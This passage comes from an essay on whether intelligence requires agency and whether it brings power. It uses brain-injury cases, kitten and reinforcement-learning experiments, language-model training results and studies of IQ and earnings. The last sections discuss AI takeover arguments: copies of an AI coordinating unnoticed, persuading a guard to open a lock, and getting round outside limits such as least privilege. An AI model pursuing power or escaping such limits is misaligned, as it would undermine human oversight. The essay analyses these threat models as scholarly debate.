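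A patient known as LD helps to choose between these explanations, because he regained much of his initiative. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed this 26-year-old kitchen aide for three years after a heroin overdose stopped his heart. At first he neither spoke nor did anything unless someone stimulated him. Between the tests at 15 and 36 months, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%. He was choosing films and going shopping on his own again. Most of his cognitive scores changed much less:

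| Test | Typical score | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing visual patterns (Raven's matrices) | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal intelligence scale | 100 | 79 | 84 |
| Words recalled without cues | 39 | 15 | 13 |
| Words recalled with or without cues | 46 | 40 | 40 |
| Words produced that begin with a given letter | 16 | 3 | 9 |
| Card-sorting rules found | 5 | 2 | 3 |

LD's scores improved only partly when his drive came back, which suggests that lack of drive was not the main reason they were poor. He produced more words, made 12 correct sorts instead of 8 on a second card-sorting test, and got better at naming the ink colour of words that spelled other colours. His returning drive may have helped, but he stayed below the usual range on all of these tests, and his scores for memory and general ability changed little. His pattern-completion score was average while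 he still had little drive. On the memory test, he had evidently learned most of the words, since he could recall them with a cue, but recovering his drive did not help him recall them without one. Unaided recall may therefore depend on something other than the initiative needed to go shopping.

Riveros and colleagues cite two other patients, one who lost drive but had no difficulty with planning and control, and another who had difficulty with planning and control but kept their drive. Together these cases support the view that initiative and cognitive ability depend on partly separate systems. Still, they are single cases, and LD's brain injury was widespread. He also developed a movement disorder, which may have hidden some of his recovery.

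A larger study, *Disconnecting force from money*, looked for the point at which action fails. The researchers compared thirteen people with auto-activation deficit and thirteen unmedicated people with Parkinson's disease. Everyone squeezed a handgrip, sometimes as hard as the researchers told them to and sometimes to win amounts of money that depended on their grip. The two groups followed the instructions about equally well and had similar skin responses to the money. But the patients with auto-activation deficit, unlike those with Parkinson's, did not adjust their force to the amount on offer. It seems they could register that one reward was better than another without trying harder for it.

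### What the examiner contributes

Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* reports that people with this condition pass intelligence and memory tests "as long as the examiner keeps urging them to continue". The examiner therefore sets the goal and keeps reviving it. If he left the professor alone with the questions, he might come back to a blank page. We couldn't tell from the professor's score of zero whether he could have answered them.

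For this reason, an ordinary intelligence test cannot detect a loss of initiative or show that initiative is unnecessary in everyday life. It can show that a person can still use much of their cognitive ability when someone else prompts them. Alfred Binet counted initiative as part of the fundamental faculty in intelligence, but an examiner who gave a child Binet's thirty tasks one by one did not measure the child's initiative.

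Neuropsychologists noticed a similar problem with patients with frontal lobe damage. According to *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess observed that standard tests rarely require people to organise their own behaviour for more than a few minutes, so they sent patients to a shopping centre with a list of errands. *Navigating the “frontal lobe paradox”* suggests asking people to make coffee without telling them how to start or where things are. *Executive Functioning in Daily Life in Parkinson's Disease* uses the Cognitive Effort Test, in which people do three tasks as quickly and accurately as possible and decide for themselves whether to do them one at a time or together.

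These tests show whether people can work out for themselves how to reach a goal, but the examiner chooses the goal. To see whether people set goals, an examiner would have to watch what they do when nobody has asked them for anything. Habib describes a 19-year-old Corsican woman whose parents left her on a bench in the village square one morning and found her sitting in the same place after sunset.

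Auto-activation deficit is evidence against the claim that a person must keep showing initiative to remain intelligent. It is much weaker evidence against the broader claim that only agents are intelligent. The businessman pursued a goal, planned and chose between actions once the bridge game began, so he was still an agent while he played. Even the sitting professor was disposed to answer questions, though not to ask them.

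Unlike the prisoner who plays chess in her head without being prompted, the patients report that their thoughts stop too. If thinking is something people do, as Ryle believed, these patients keep the ability to do it but seldom use it by themselves. Laplane and Dubois wrote that outside stimulation, such as a prompt, can totally reverse the condition, but Habib notes that it sometimes fails.

These cases don't show whether someone could become intelligent without initiative, since the businessman had learned bridge and the professor had built his career before they fell ill. It would help to know whether their abilities fade after decades of inactivity, but Kaphan, Barbeau and colleagues (2014), in *Ganser-like Syndrome After Loss of Psychic Self-activation Syndrome*, note that there are very few data on this. They followed one patient for 25 years. The lack of self-activation stayed equally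 severe, but the patient gradually developed signs of Ganser syndrome, in which people give answers that are slightly and oddly wrong. Because this was a single patient with an unusual complication, the case can't show what normally happens.

### High scores and bad decisions

People often cite another patient, EVR, as an example of intelligence without effective agency. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described him in 1985. He had been a responsible man, successful at work and at home, until surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was 35. The operation damaged both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that EVR then lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised, he went bankrupt in an ill-advised business venture, his long marriage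 ended, and he eventually had to move in with his parents. Yet he did normally or better on virtually every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and planning.

EVR had initiative, since someone without it would be unlikely to start a business. His case shows that a person can score high on tests and still make bad decisions, but not that someone with high scores can lack initiative. He also got perfect scores on the card-sorting test that the professor failed.

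*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a gambling game that could detect EVR's problem in a laboratory. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and makes 100 choices from four decks of cards. Every card in two of the decks pays $100, but after penalties, ten cards bring an average loss of $250. Cards in the other two decks pay only $50, but ten of them bring a gain of $250. The 44 healthy players tried all four decks and gradually came to prefer the profitable ones. EVR and six similar patients kept returning to the losing decks, and EVR did no better when he played again a day, a month or six months later. Nine people with damage to other parts of the brain played normally.

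Bechara and colleagues thought that such patients knew their options and could imagine what might happen, but could not act on this knowledge. If so, EVR's cognitive ability was intact and his agency was impaired. Later studies make this less clear. In those that Schneider and Koenigs review, people with similar damage found fewer workable solutions to open-ended problems, such as how to calm an angry friend at a party or what to do about a restaurant bill they couldn't pay. Their preferences were also inconsistent. For example, someone might prefer a first item to a second and the second to a third, but choose the third over the first.

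Choosing good plans is part of cognitive ability as well as part of acting effectively, so the tests EVR took measured only some of his cognitive ability, and his high scores do not show that all of it was intact. This supports the separating view's warning against judging a mind only by success or failure. But it is little help in deciding whether intelligence depends on agency, because after his operation EVR was still an agent who reasoned well about many things and badly about others.

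### Initiative without movement

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious and may want to do many things, but damage to the brainstem has left most of them able only to blink and move their eyes.

In 2008, a team of neuropsychologists published the results of tests that such people could answer with their eyes. The team tested ten people, one to six years after the injury, on memory, attention, language, planning and verbal intelligence. None had reduced verbal intelligence. Five had difficulty with at least one other test, and the researchers could link the problem to further damage outside the brainstem in three of them. The other two showed only weakness or fatigue on one or two tasks. One patient with damage confined to the brainstem, whom the team tested repeatedly, had regained good cognitive abilities within six months of the injury.

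*Evidence of persisting cognitive impairment in a case series of patients* (2009), by a second group of researchers, was less encouraging. It compared nine people with locked-in syndrome to seven with damage to the frontal lobes or nearby areas and to sixteen healthy people, and reported lasting cognitive problems in the locked-in group. Both studies are small, and neither can easily separate the effects of paralysis from those of accompanying brain damage. But even one person who reasons normally while locked in is enough to show that intelligence can survive the loss of most of the power to act on the world.

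Like the patients with auto-activation deficit, these people developed their intelligence while they could still move. They are also still agents, since they choose what to say and spell it out one letter at a time. Their cases therefore refute a version of the dependence view that requires a mind to keep moving its body, but not one that requires only goals and a disposition to pursue them.

Children who have never been able to walk provide better evidence about how intelligence develops. Spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease, destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. In 2002, the child psychiatrist Alexander von Gontard and his colleagues tested 96 children and adolescents with the disease and found that their average intelligence was within the normal range. Some of the most severely affected had never sat or walked without help, but they could look around, speak and ask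 other people to fetch things. The results suggest that children can develop normal intelligence with much less physical action than most perform, though they may still need some.

### Flies that turn for no outside reason

Initiative without much intelligence is easier to find. A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human's. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) tethered flies inside an evenly lit white drum that gave them nothing to react to. As the flies beat their wings, a meter recorded each time they tried to turn left or right. They still made sudden attempts to turn throughout.

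Maye and colleagues tested whether these turns were just the result of noise in the fly's nervous system. If they were, the turns should have come at random, like the clicks of a Geiger counter, but there were too many long intervals between them. The researchers then considered a more complicated kind of noise, whose average rate also varies at random. To test it, they shuffled each fly's intervals. The original order had a structure that the shuffled versions lacked, so the timing of one turn depended partly on earlier ones. The best explanation was that the fly's brain has its own mechanism for starting turns, and that this mechanism is very sensitive to small changes.

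Björn Brembs suggests in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2010) that such behaviour is useful because it makes an animal harder for predators to predict and helps it find food that an animal with fixed responses would miss.

The flies therefore start actions without a prompt, which the professor seldom did. But the experiment does not show that they set goals, since a dripping tap can also produce a complicated rhythm without outside control, even though it has no goals. Flies learn from experience, so they have some cognitive ability. They are good evidence that a little initiative requires very little intelligence. This supports half of the independence view without contradicting the dependence view.

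### Kittens that moved and kittens that rode

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment on whether learning requires action. They studied ten pairs of kittens, each pair from a different litter, that had spent most of their early lives in the dark. For a few hours a day, each pair went into a striped drum with a small carousel inside. One kitten walked in a harness, and its movements turned the carousel. The other rode in a basket on the opposite side, so it saw much the same things at the same time but did not cause the changes in what it saw.

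Simply Psychology's *Held and Hein (1963) Kitten carosel* reports that the kittens that walked developed normal visually guided behaviour, while those that rode did not. Active kittens stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, and kept away from the apparent drop beneath a sheet of glass. Passive kittens generally did neither, but they caught up after about two days of moving freely in a lit room.

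The experiment suits this question unusually well because the two kittens differed mainly in whether they controlled their own movement. In 1970, Hein, Held and Gower addressed the objection that the passive kitten had learned to sit still or become frightened, rather than failed to learn from what it saw. They let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. Each kitten could later guide its movements by sight only with the eye it had used while walking. Fear or passivity could not explain this difference, because both eyes belonged to the same kitten.

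Another criticism is that a kitten riding round a striped drum has little reason to look at anything. Richard Walk and his colleagues found that kittens that couldn't walk about could still learn to perceive depth if they had something interesting to watch, such as moving toy cars. Walking may therefore have helped Held and Hein's active kittens partly because it made them pay attention.

Even without this criticism, the experiment supports only a limited form of the dependence view. The researchers tested whether kittens could use sight to guide their movements, so it is not surprising that practice in moving helped. The passive kittens might have recognised a familiar pattern just as well as the active ones. The results therefore give more support to the claim that learning to act requires acting than to the claim that no mind can become intelligent without acting.

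In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Georg Ostrovski and colleagues at DeepMind applied the same idea to computer programs, training pairs of them on Atari video games. The active program played and learned from the results. The passive one had the same design and learned from the same games, but never chose a move. When it later played for itself, it usually did far worse. One reason was that it could overestimate a move the active program never made, and the recorded games would not correct the mistake. An active program that overestimates a move will soon try it and learn from the result. This supports Chai and Railton's argument that every action is an experiment, though here too the researchers tested the ability to act.

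### What language models learn before they act

Language models provide a much larger test of learning without action. In the first stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training process adjusts it according to what came next. Like the passive kitten, the model has no control over what it sees, though it receives far more input. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the process rewards successful attempts, so it learns partly from the results of what it does.

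The second stage can greatly improve a model's performance. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported on a model that had finished the first stage and then practised on problems with checkable answers, without being shown worked solutions. Its success rate on a demanding American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

We can't tell from these numbers whether practice gave the model new abilities or made it better at using those it had. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by giving models many attempts at each problem. The models that had practised did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more of the problems at least once when given hundreds. Practice seemed to have taught the models to choose reliably among methods they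 had already learned from text, and to neglect some of those methods.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA soon found a different result in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks, including logic puzzles. It then solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. So training by trial and error can add new abilities as well as improve the use of old ones, but it may take a lot of training on a suitable range of problems.

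If intelligence could arise only in a learner that acts, the models should have had hardly any cognitive ability after the first stage, but Yue and colleagues' results show otherwise. A defender of the dependence view can reply that the texts came from people who had built things, run experiments and argued with one another, so the models, like AlphaFold, benefited from other agents' actions. This reply concedes, however, that the learner itself does not have to act. Even in the second stage a model has little initiative, since its trainers choose the problems, as AlphaZero's designers chose its games.

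### New mathematics from assigned problems

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

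The model showed almost no independence in what it worked on. People had chosen every problem, and mathematicians had often spent years finding out which questions were worth asking. In this respect the model was like the professor, who gave good answers once someone else had spoken. But it showed a good deal of independence in how it worked, because a single prompt does not specify which lemmas to prove or when to give up on an approach, and the model had to make these choices itself.

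This is strong evidence against the claim that a mind must choose its own problems to discover anything new. It is weaker evidence against Deutsch, who could reply, as with the Riemann hypothesis, that these are proofs and not explanations of the world. The questions were clear before the model began, and it did not need to change them to answer them correctly.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to research in which the researcher must decide what to find out next. Jaffe and Sherburn gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent, the same throughout, ran them. The model used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts.

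Because the coding agent was kept fixed, differences in programming skill could not explain the result. The setup also shows that the part of an experiment that takes the most judgement can be done by a system that does not carry out the experiment. This is encouraging for proposals such as Scientist AI, which would leave the experiments to others. But the model was still choosing actions and learning from their results, even though another program performed them, so someone who thinks that inquiry is a form of agency could count TasteVal as support. The model did not decide that these eight tasks were worth attempting, so its success required initiative about methods but not about final goals.

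### Findings that would settle the dispute

Researchers could test the claim that no mind becomes intelligent without acting by combining the kitten experiment with the training of language models. Two identical systems would learn from the same stream of observations, but only one would control what happened next. The observations would have to come from a world without people, such as recordings of weather, rivers and falling rocks, so that neither system could learn from the results of human experiments. Researchers would ask both systems to predict what would happen if someone intervened, such as by damming a river that had always flowed freely. If the passive system answered as well as the active one, the claim would be false. If it still failed after any practical amount of observation, the claim would be much more plausible than it is now. The Atari experiment doesn't settle this because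 it measured only how well the programs played.

The claim that only agents are intelligent is harder to test, because almost any evidence of thought involves a response, and a defender can call that response an action, even if it is only imagining something when instructed to. Researchers would need signs of reasoning in someone who was not trying to do anything, such as brain activity showing that a completely passive listener had noticed a flaw in an argument. Even then, a defender could say that the listener was disposed to object. If every possible result fits the claim, the disagreement is probably about how to use the word "agent".

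Researchers could test Deutsch's view more directly by giving two copies of a model the same puzzling data and the same question, which would rest on a mistaken assumption they did not reveal. One copy would be free to replace the question, while the other would have to answer it as written. If the restricted copy found equally good explanations over many such puzzles, general intelligence would not require even the freedom to revise a question. If only the copy that could replace the question succeeded, this would support a moderate version of Deutsch's view. The stronger version, in which a mind must also be free to abandon the subject altogether, would gain support only if a third copy with that freedom did better still.

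A similar experiment is possible with people who have auto-activation deficit. A neurologist could show a former scientist with the condition an unexplained observation and keep encouraging him with prompts that contain no information, such as "go on". The neurologist would have to compare him with people who have the same trouble with card sorting but normal drive, since otherwise a failure might come from damage to reasoning. If the scientist found a good explanation, this would show that the initiative needed for creative thought can come from somebody else.

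## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

Intelligence tends to bring people some power, but a person's intelligence test score is a poor guide to how much they will have. Researchers have rarely measured power itself. They have instead measured pay, rank and leadership, which are only rough signs of it.

### Education, pay and leadership

Most of these studies report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. If intelligence and income had a correlation of 1, we could work out people's incomes exactly from their test scores. If the correlation were 0, fitting a straight line to the data would not help us predict income from the scores.

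*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) collects results from meta-analyses, which pool many earlier studies. Its figures for education, occupation and income come from Strenze's 2007 meta-analysis of studies that followed people over time.

| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence | Studies | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 59 | 84,828 |
| Occupation | 0.43 | 45 | 72,290 |
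| Becoming a leader in a group | 0.25 | 65 | not given |
| Income | 0.20 | 31 | 58,758 |
| Popularity in a group | 0.10 | 38 | not given |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 | 5 | 862 |

Intelligence is strongly linked to education and much more weakly to income. But nothing Strenze lists predicts income well. Even education, the best predictor, has a correlation of only 0.29 with it. Parents' income predicts it about as well as intelligence does, and an outgoing personality half as well. The low figures for popularity and negotiation matter because power often depends on other people's consent, though the negotiation figure comes from only five studies.

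Strenze describes three possible reasons why people with higher test scores tend to be more successful. Intelligent people may be better at solving problems. Well-off parents may help their children get both higher scores and better jobs. Or colleges and employers may select people by their scores, so that a high score creates opportunities whatever the test measures. Most of the studies he reviews still find an effect of intelligence after allowing for the parents' education, occupation and income, so family background can't be the whole explanation. Researchers have hardly tested whether selection by score explains the link.

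*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004), the main source on leadership, pooled 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between the two, or 0.27 after correcting for range restriction. A sample of army officers, for example, leaves out everyone who failed the entrance exam, and the narrower range of ability makes the link with leadership look weaker. The correlation was higher when other people judged a person's intelligence than when the person took a written test. Seeming clever may help people to become leaders, or people may assume that their leaders are clever.

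Very high intelligence may make a leader less effective. Fradera (2017) describes a study by John Antonakis and colleagues that found signs of this among 379 middle managers in 30 countries. The managers' average IQ was 111.

### Chief executives and politicians

For decades, the military tested nearly every Swedish man at 18. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) uses the results for 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom later ran companies. Each man took a cognitive test and had an interview with a psychologist, who rated him higher if he showed persistence, emotional stability, initiative and a willingness to take responsibility. The paper calls this rating noncognitive ability.

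The median chief executive of a large company had scored higher than 83% of the population on the cognitive test and 92% in the interview, and was taller than 74%. In predicting who would become a chief executive, the interview rating had a weight of 58%, the cognitive score 31% and height 12%. This gives some support to Karpathy's view that agency matters more than intelligence, but initiative was only one part of the interview rating, and we can't tell how much it contributed.

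These traits were far from enough to get someone the job. For every large-company chief executive, there were more than 100 male managers who had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive but never reached such a post during the seven years of the study. The traits also explain little of chief executives' pay. Chief executives of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and Adams and colleagues estimate that they earned 9.7 times as much as people with the same traits.

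Heirs who run family firms can be compared with the dull king. They scored about half a standard deviation, or 7 to 8 IQ points, lower on the cognitive test than chief executives of companies outside family control. Founders, who had to build their companies, scored only slightly higher than the heirs, so inheritance alone doesn't seem to explain the gap.

Sweden's politicians also did well on the military tests. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses records of about 150,000 nominated and 53,000 elected politicians to study local politicians and members of parliament. An earlier draft reports that local politicians were, on average, significantly more intelligent and better leaders than the population they represented. This remained true when Dal Bó and colleagues accounted for the politicians' family backgrounds, so the politicians had not simply inherited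 an advantage from privileged parents.

### Does ability level off among top earners?

Researchers disagree about whether cognitive ability keeps rising at the top of the income scale. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the test results of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Ability and pay were closely related overall, but average ability stopped rising above €60,000 a year, at about one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. According to Linköping University (2023), ability also did not explain differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament.

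Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected a plateau because they thought social background and cumulative advantage, in which early success makes later success easier, would matter more than ability near the top. A statement from the University of Amsterdam (2023) also mentions luck, and notes that the study covered only cognitive skills among men in Sweden.

Within weeks, the economist Marko Terviö had looked for the same pattern in Finland and not found it. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), he used very similar military tests and measured earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45. Average ability rose faster towards the top of the earnings range. Among the top 1% of earners, 29% had the highest of the nine possible test grades. He could not explain why two neighbouring countries with such similar data differed.

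Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024), in *Steeper at the Top*, compared Finland with Norway using records of more than 350,000 men in each country, and found nearly the same pattern in both. The top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation higher on cognitive tests than men with middling incomes. Those men in turn scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1%. Hardly any of the top earners had the lowest scores, but some men with high scores earned very little.

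### Why the cleverest people do not rule

The most powerful people in the world are not the most intelligent. We should expect this if intelligence is one of many things that help people gain power, so it does not show that intelligence is of little use.

Suppose that power and ability both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3, a little higher than the figures for leadership. For a person whose power is a given number of standard deviations above average,

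expected ability = 0.3 × power,

with both in standard deviations. Someone 4 standard deviations up in power, a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches, would on average be 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 standard deviations up in ability. That is an IQ of 118, which more than a tenth of the population exceeds. To get so far, a person usually needs a lot of luck, ambition or family connections, and someone who has enough of these does not need to be a genius as well.

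The figure of 118 is an average. About two thirds of people at that level of power would have IQs between 104 and 132, and about a fifth would have an IQ above 130, compared with 2% of the whole population. Someone with an IQ of 130 would be about 13 times as likely to reach that level as someone with an IQ of 100. Even a weak correlation can therefore greatly affect a person's chances of reaching the very top, although those chances remain tiny.

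The Swedish chief executives fit this calculation well. The median chief executive of a large company earned more than 99.9% of the population, which puts him 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.3, his expected ability would be higher than that of 82% of the population, and the actual figure was 83%. The close match is probably partly coincidence, since Strenze's correlation for income is only 0.20 and companies choose their chief executives for reasons other than earning power.

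The formula also assumes that the relationship between intelligence and power remains linear at the highest levels of power. If ability levels off there, as it did in the Swedish study of wages, rulers will be less intelligent than the formula predicts. If it rises more steeply, as in Finland and Norway, they will be more intelligent. No country publishes IQ scores for enough heads of government to test this.

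### Authority and trust

Patel, who used Stalin as a counterexample to his own definition of intelligence, remarks that "physicists are not running the world" and suspects that extreme power may have more to do with height than with abstract reasoning. Swedish chief executives, however, stood out more in cognitive ability than in height, and cognitive ability had more than twice the weight of height in predicting who became a chief executive.

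Patel's own account of power is more persuasive. He thinks real-world power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to work together. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government he leads as legitimate. Hobbes likewise traced the greatest human power to the consent of many people. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled us about power, because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning and left out most other sources of power.

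This explains why an office carries power, but not who gets the office. Swedish parties and voters had disproportionately given offices to people who did well on tests at 18. If people trust those who seem competent, part of the effect of intelligence on power will come through trust.

Patel also borrows the economist Garett Jones's argument that intelligence might do more for a country than for the person who has it. According to Patel, a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. The proposed reason is that intelligence has spillover effects, in that people in smarter societies save more, cooperate better, and can organise projects as complicated as making semiconductors. Patel thinks having lots of people like Trevithick, who died poor, helped Britain acquire an empire.

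Critics have attacked the data on national IQ. Much of this research relies on figures from Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who in 2002 published average IQs for 185 countries but had test results for only 81 of them. They estimated the rest from neighbouring countries, and some of their test results came from small or unrepresentative groups. In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and his colleagues reviewed studies from sub-Saharan Africa and estimated the average IQ there at about 82, whereas Lynn and Vanhanen had put it at around 70 or lower. Wicherts and others also doubt that the tests measure the same thing in countries where many people have had little schooling. And since malnutrition and poor schools lower test scores, a country's wealth may raise its average IQ as well as result from it.

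Averaging also creates a statistical problem that better data would not solve. Suppose income depended only on ability and luck, with a correlation of 0.3 between ability and income, and nobody's ability helped anyone else. In averages over millions of people, good and bad luck would nearly cancel out, so average ability would predict average income almost perfectly even without spillovers.

If intelligence has spillovers, an extra point of average IQ should raise a country's income by a larger percentage than an extra IQ point raises the income of one person living there. Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that the effect on countries is much larger. But countries with different test scores also differ in their laws, institutions and history, so it is hard to know how much of this effect is due to intelligence.

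### Narayanan and Kapoor on power and tools

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think debates about AI should stop relying on the word "intelligence". In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the property that matters is power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Their main evidence is that people today have almost the same bodies and brains as prehistoric people, yet can change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this difference in power to knowledge, tools and technology.

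AI is one of those tools, so they compare an AI system with people using AI rather than with unaided people. They see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than people acting with its help.

The history Narayanan and Kapoor describe does show that power can grow enormously while brains stay the same. But people first had to think of the tools, as oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. Knowledge is also hard to classify purely as a tool. Someone who learns statistics can reason better about many subjects, so part of what Narayanan and Kapoor count as technology is an improvement in cognitive ability.

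Narayanan and Kapoor locate the danger from AI in the power that systems have, as distinct from their capabilities. They accept that capabilities will keep increasing but think that people can prevent this from leading to dangerous amounts of power. The usual account, by contrast, is that more capable systems gain more power and people then lose control of them. One safeguard they suggest is the security principle of "least privilege", giving a system access only to what its task requires. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. They also admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

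A locked door is an outside limit of this kind. It holds a clever prisoner and a dull one equally well, provided that neither can pick the lock or persuade the guard to open it. The argument therefore depends partly on how persuasive AI can become.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests or at forecasting political events such as elections. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limit on human ability. Chess players lack computing power, medical researchers lack knowledge, and in writing the limits are intrinsic to the task. More computing power removes only the first kind, and he thinks most tasks are not like chess.

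The writer Scott Alexander replied that there is no reason to expect evolution to have made people the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that their claim was about trained teams with good data and simple computer tools, not biological limits. They believe such teams can already extract nearly all the information there is.

By 2026 their prediction that AI would not do much better than the best people at forecasting looked doubtful. oliviahelens cites figures from the Forecasting Research Institute in which language models had overtaken the median member of the public and were about 20% behind the best human forecasters. The institute projected that the models would catch up by the middle of 2027. Catching up would not refute the prediction, but there is no sign in these figures that progress will stop at that point.

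The evidence on persuasion is harder to interpret. In an experiment that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than a human opponent in online debates when it had some personal information about the person it was debating. But participants only had to say whether they agreed. Narayanan and Kapoor had already complained that people in such tests have little or nothing at stake, and that even in the stricter tests they only have to give up something like a £20 bonus to charity. Changing someone's opinion about a debating topic is much easier than persuading a guard to risk his job.

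### Would machines follow the human pattern?

All the correlations so far come from comparing people with people. Several replies to Patel and to Narayanan and Kapoor say that these correlations are weak evidence about machines.

One reply is that people are too similar to one another to be a good guide to superintelligent machines. A reader on Patel's blog suggests that the gap between people and such a machine may be more like the gap between lions and people than the gap between two people. Yudkowsky has long made a similar argument. He puts a village idiot and Einstein close together on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice and chimpanzees.

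This is range restriction again, and we can calculate how much it might matter. Suppose each standard deviation of ability adds 0.3 standard deviations of power, and the rest depends on other things. If ability varied ten times as widely as it does among people, while everything else varied as much as before, the correlation would rise from 0.3 to 0.95. A weak correlation among people is therefore compatible with a very strong one among people and machines together. But the calculation assumes that extra ability keeps adding power at the same rate far beyond the human range, and researchers disagree about whether it does so even among the top tenth of earners.

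It also assumes that one scale of ability covers both people and machines, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues against a single line from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence, because a system may be superhuman at some tasks and far below people at others. In people, different strengths tend to go together. Terviö found a correlation of 0.41 between recruits' cognitive and noncognitive scores, so some of the apparent benefit of being clever may come from being confident or motivated. A machine could be excellent at mathematics but lack the other qualities that help a mathematician get promoted.

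Another reply is that AI can be copied. A firm can't duplicate an outstanding engineer, but it can run a thousand copies of a program if it has enough computers. One of Patel's readers imagines thousands of nearly identical copies pursuing shared goals in ways that people could not prevent or perhaps even notice. Another, on his blog, points out that a single AI is already a collective, because its copies can share memories. Patel had discussed these advantages in an earlier essay on fully automated firms, which he expects to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways.

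If people gain power through trust and cooperation, a system that could cooperate easily with copies of itself would need other people's trust less. This is a serious problem for Patel's comparison with human rulers. But the copies would still need computers, electricity and access to other people's property, and they would often make the same mistakes. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, a majority will be right 78% of the time. Copies can divide up the work, but three copies that always agree will still be right only 70% of the time because they can't correct one another.

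The last reply is that winning trust also takes thought. In *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), Yudkowsky mocked people who say that success takes more than intelligence, as if charisma came from the kidneys instead of the brain. Knowing what a voter fears or when a rival is bluffing does seem to involve modelling one's surroundings. On this view, the weak link between IQ and negotiation shows only that IQ tests leave out much of social intelligence.

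That is plausible, but it can easily become impossible to disprove. If intelligence included everything that helps people gain power, it would always bring power. We need to test social understanding without looking at who gets promoted, for instance by asking people to predict how strangers will react. Some of what the Swedish psychologists rated, such as emotional stability, would probably not count as understanding.

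Machines may also gain power because people give it to them. A reader commenting on Patel's blog observes that the institutions that make AI more capable also use it in the economy, defence and government. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe a future where chief executives leave most of their big decisions to AI. The executives would keep the authority that Patel considers the real source of power, but AI would decide how to use it.

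### Evidence that would help

Nobody can assign intelligence to people at random, so human studies can't easily separate its effects from those of family, schooling and luck. With AI systems, researchers can vary the model and its resources separately. They could put increasingly capable models in charge of identical small businesses, with the same money, permissions and customers, and compare the profits. Running the same model with different amounts of money would show how much resources matter by comparison. If the gains shrank with each improvement in the model, the pattern would resemble that of the Swedish earners, and if they grew, it would be closer to that of the Finnish and Norwegian ones.

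People should run some of the businesses with the same models as assistants, since Narayanan and Kapoor claim that this is the right comparison. oliviahelens recalls that Garry Kasparov promoted chess teams of one person and one computer after he lost to Deep Blue, and that by about 2013 the person no longer contributed anything. If human managers also stopped improving the results, it would make little sense to keep crediting the human team with the machine's ability. If the mixed teams stayed ahead as the models improved, Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be much better supported.

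This kind of controlled experiment would miss what happens when a system can gain new permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their testing project into an early warning system for AI agents that cross important capability thresholds, and they stress that such capabilities are not always enough to affect the world. It would also help to record the money, accounts and authority that companies give each new model. If better models regularly get wider access, the outside limits on their power depend partly on their intelligence.
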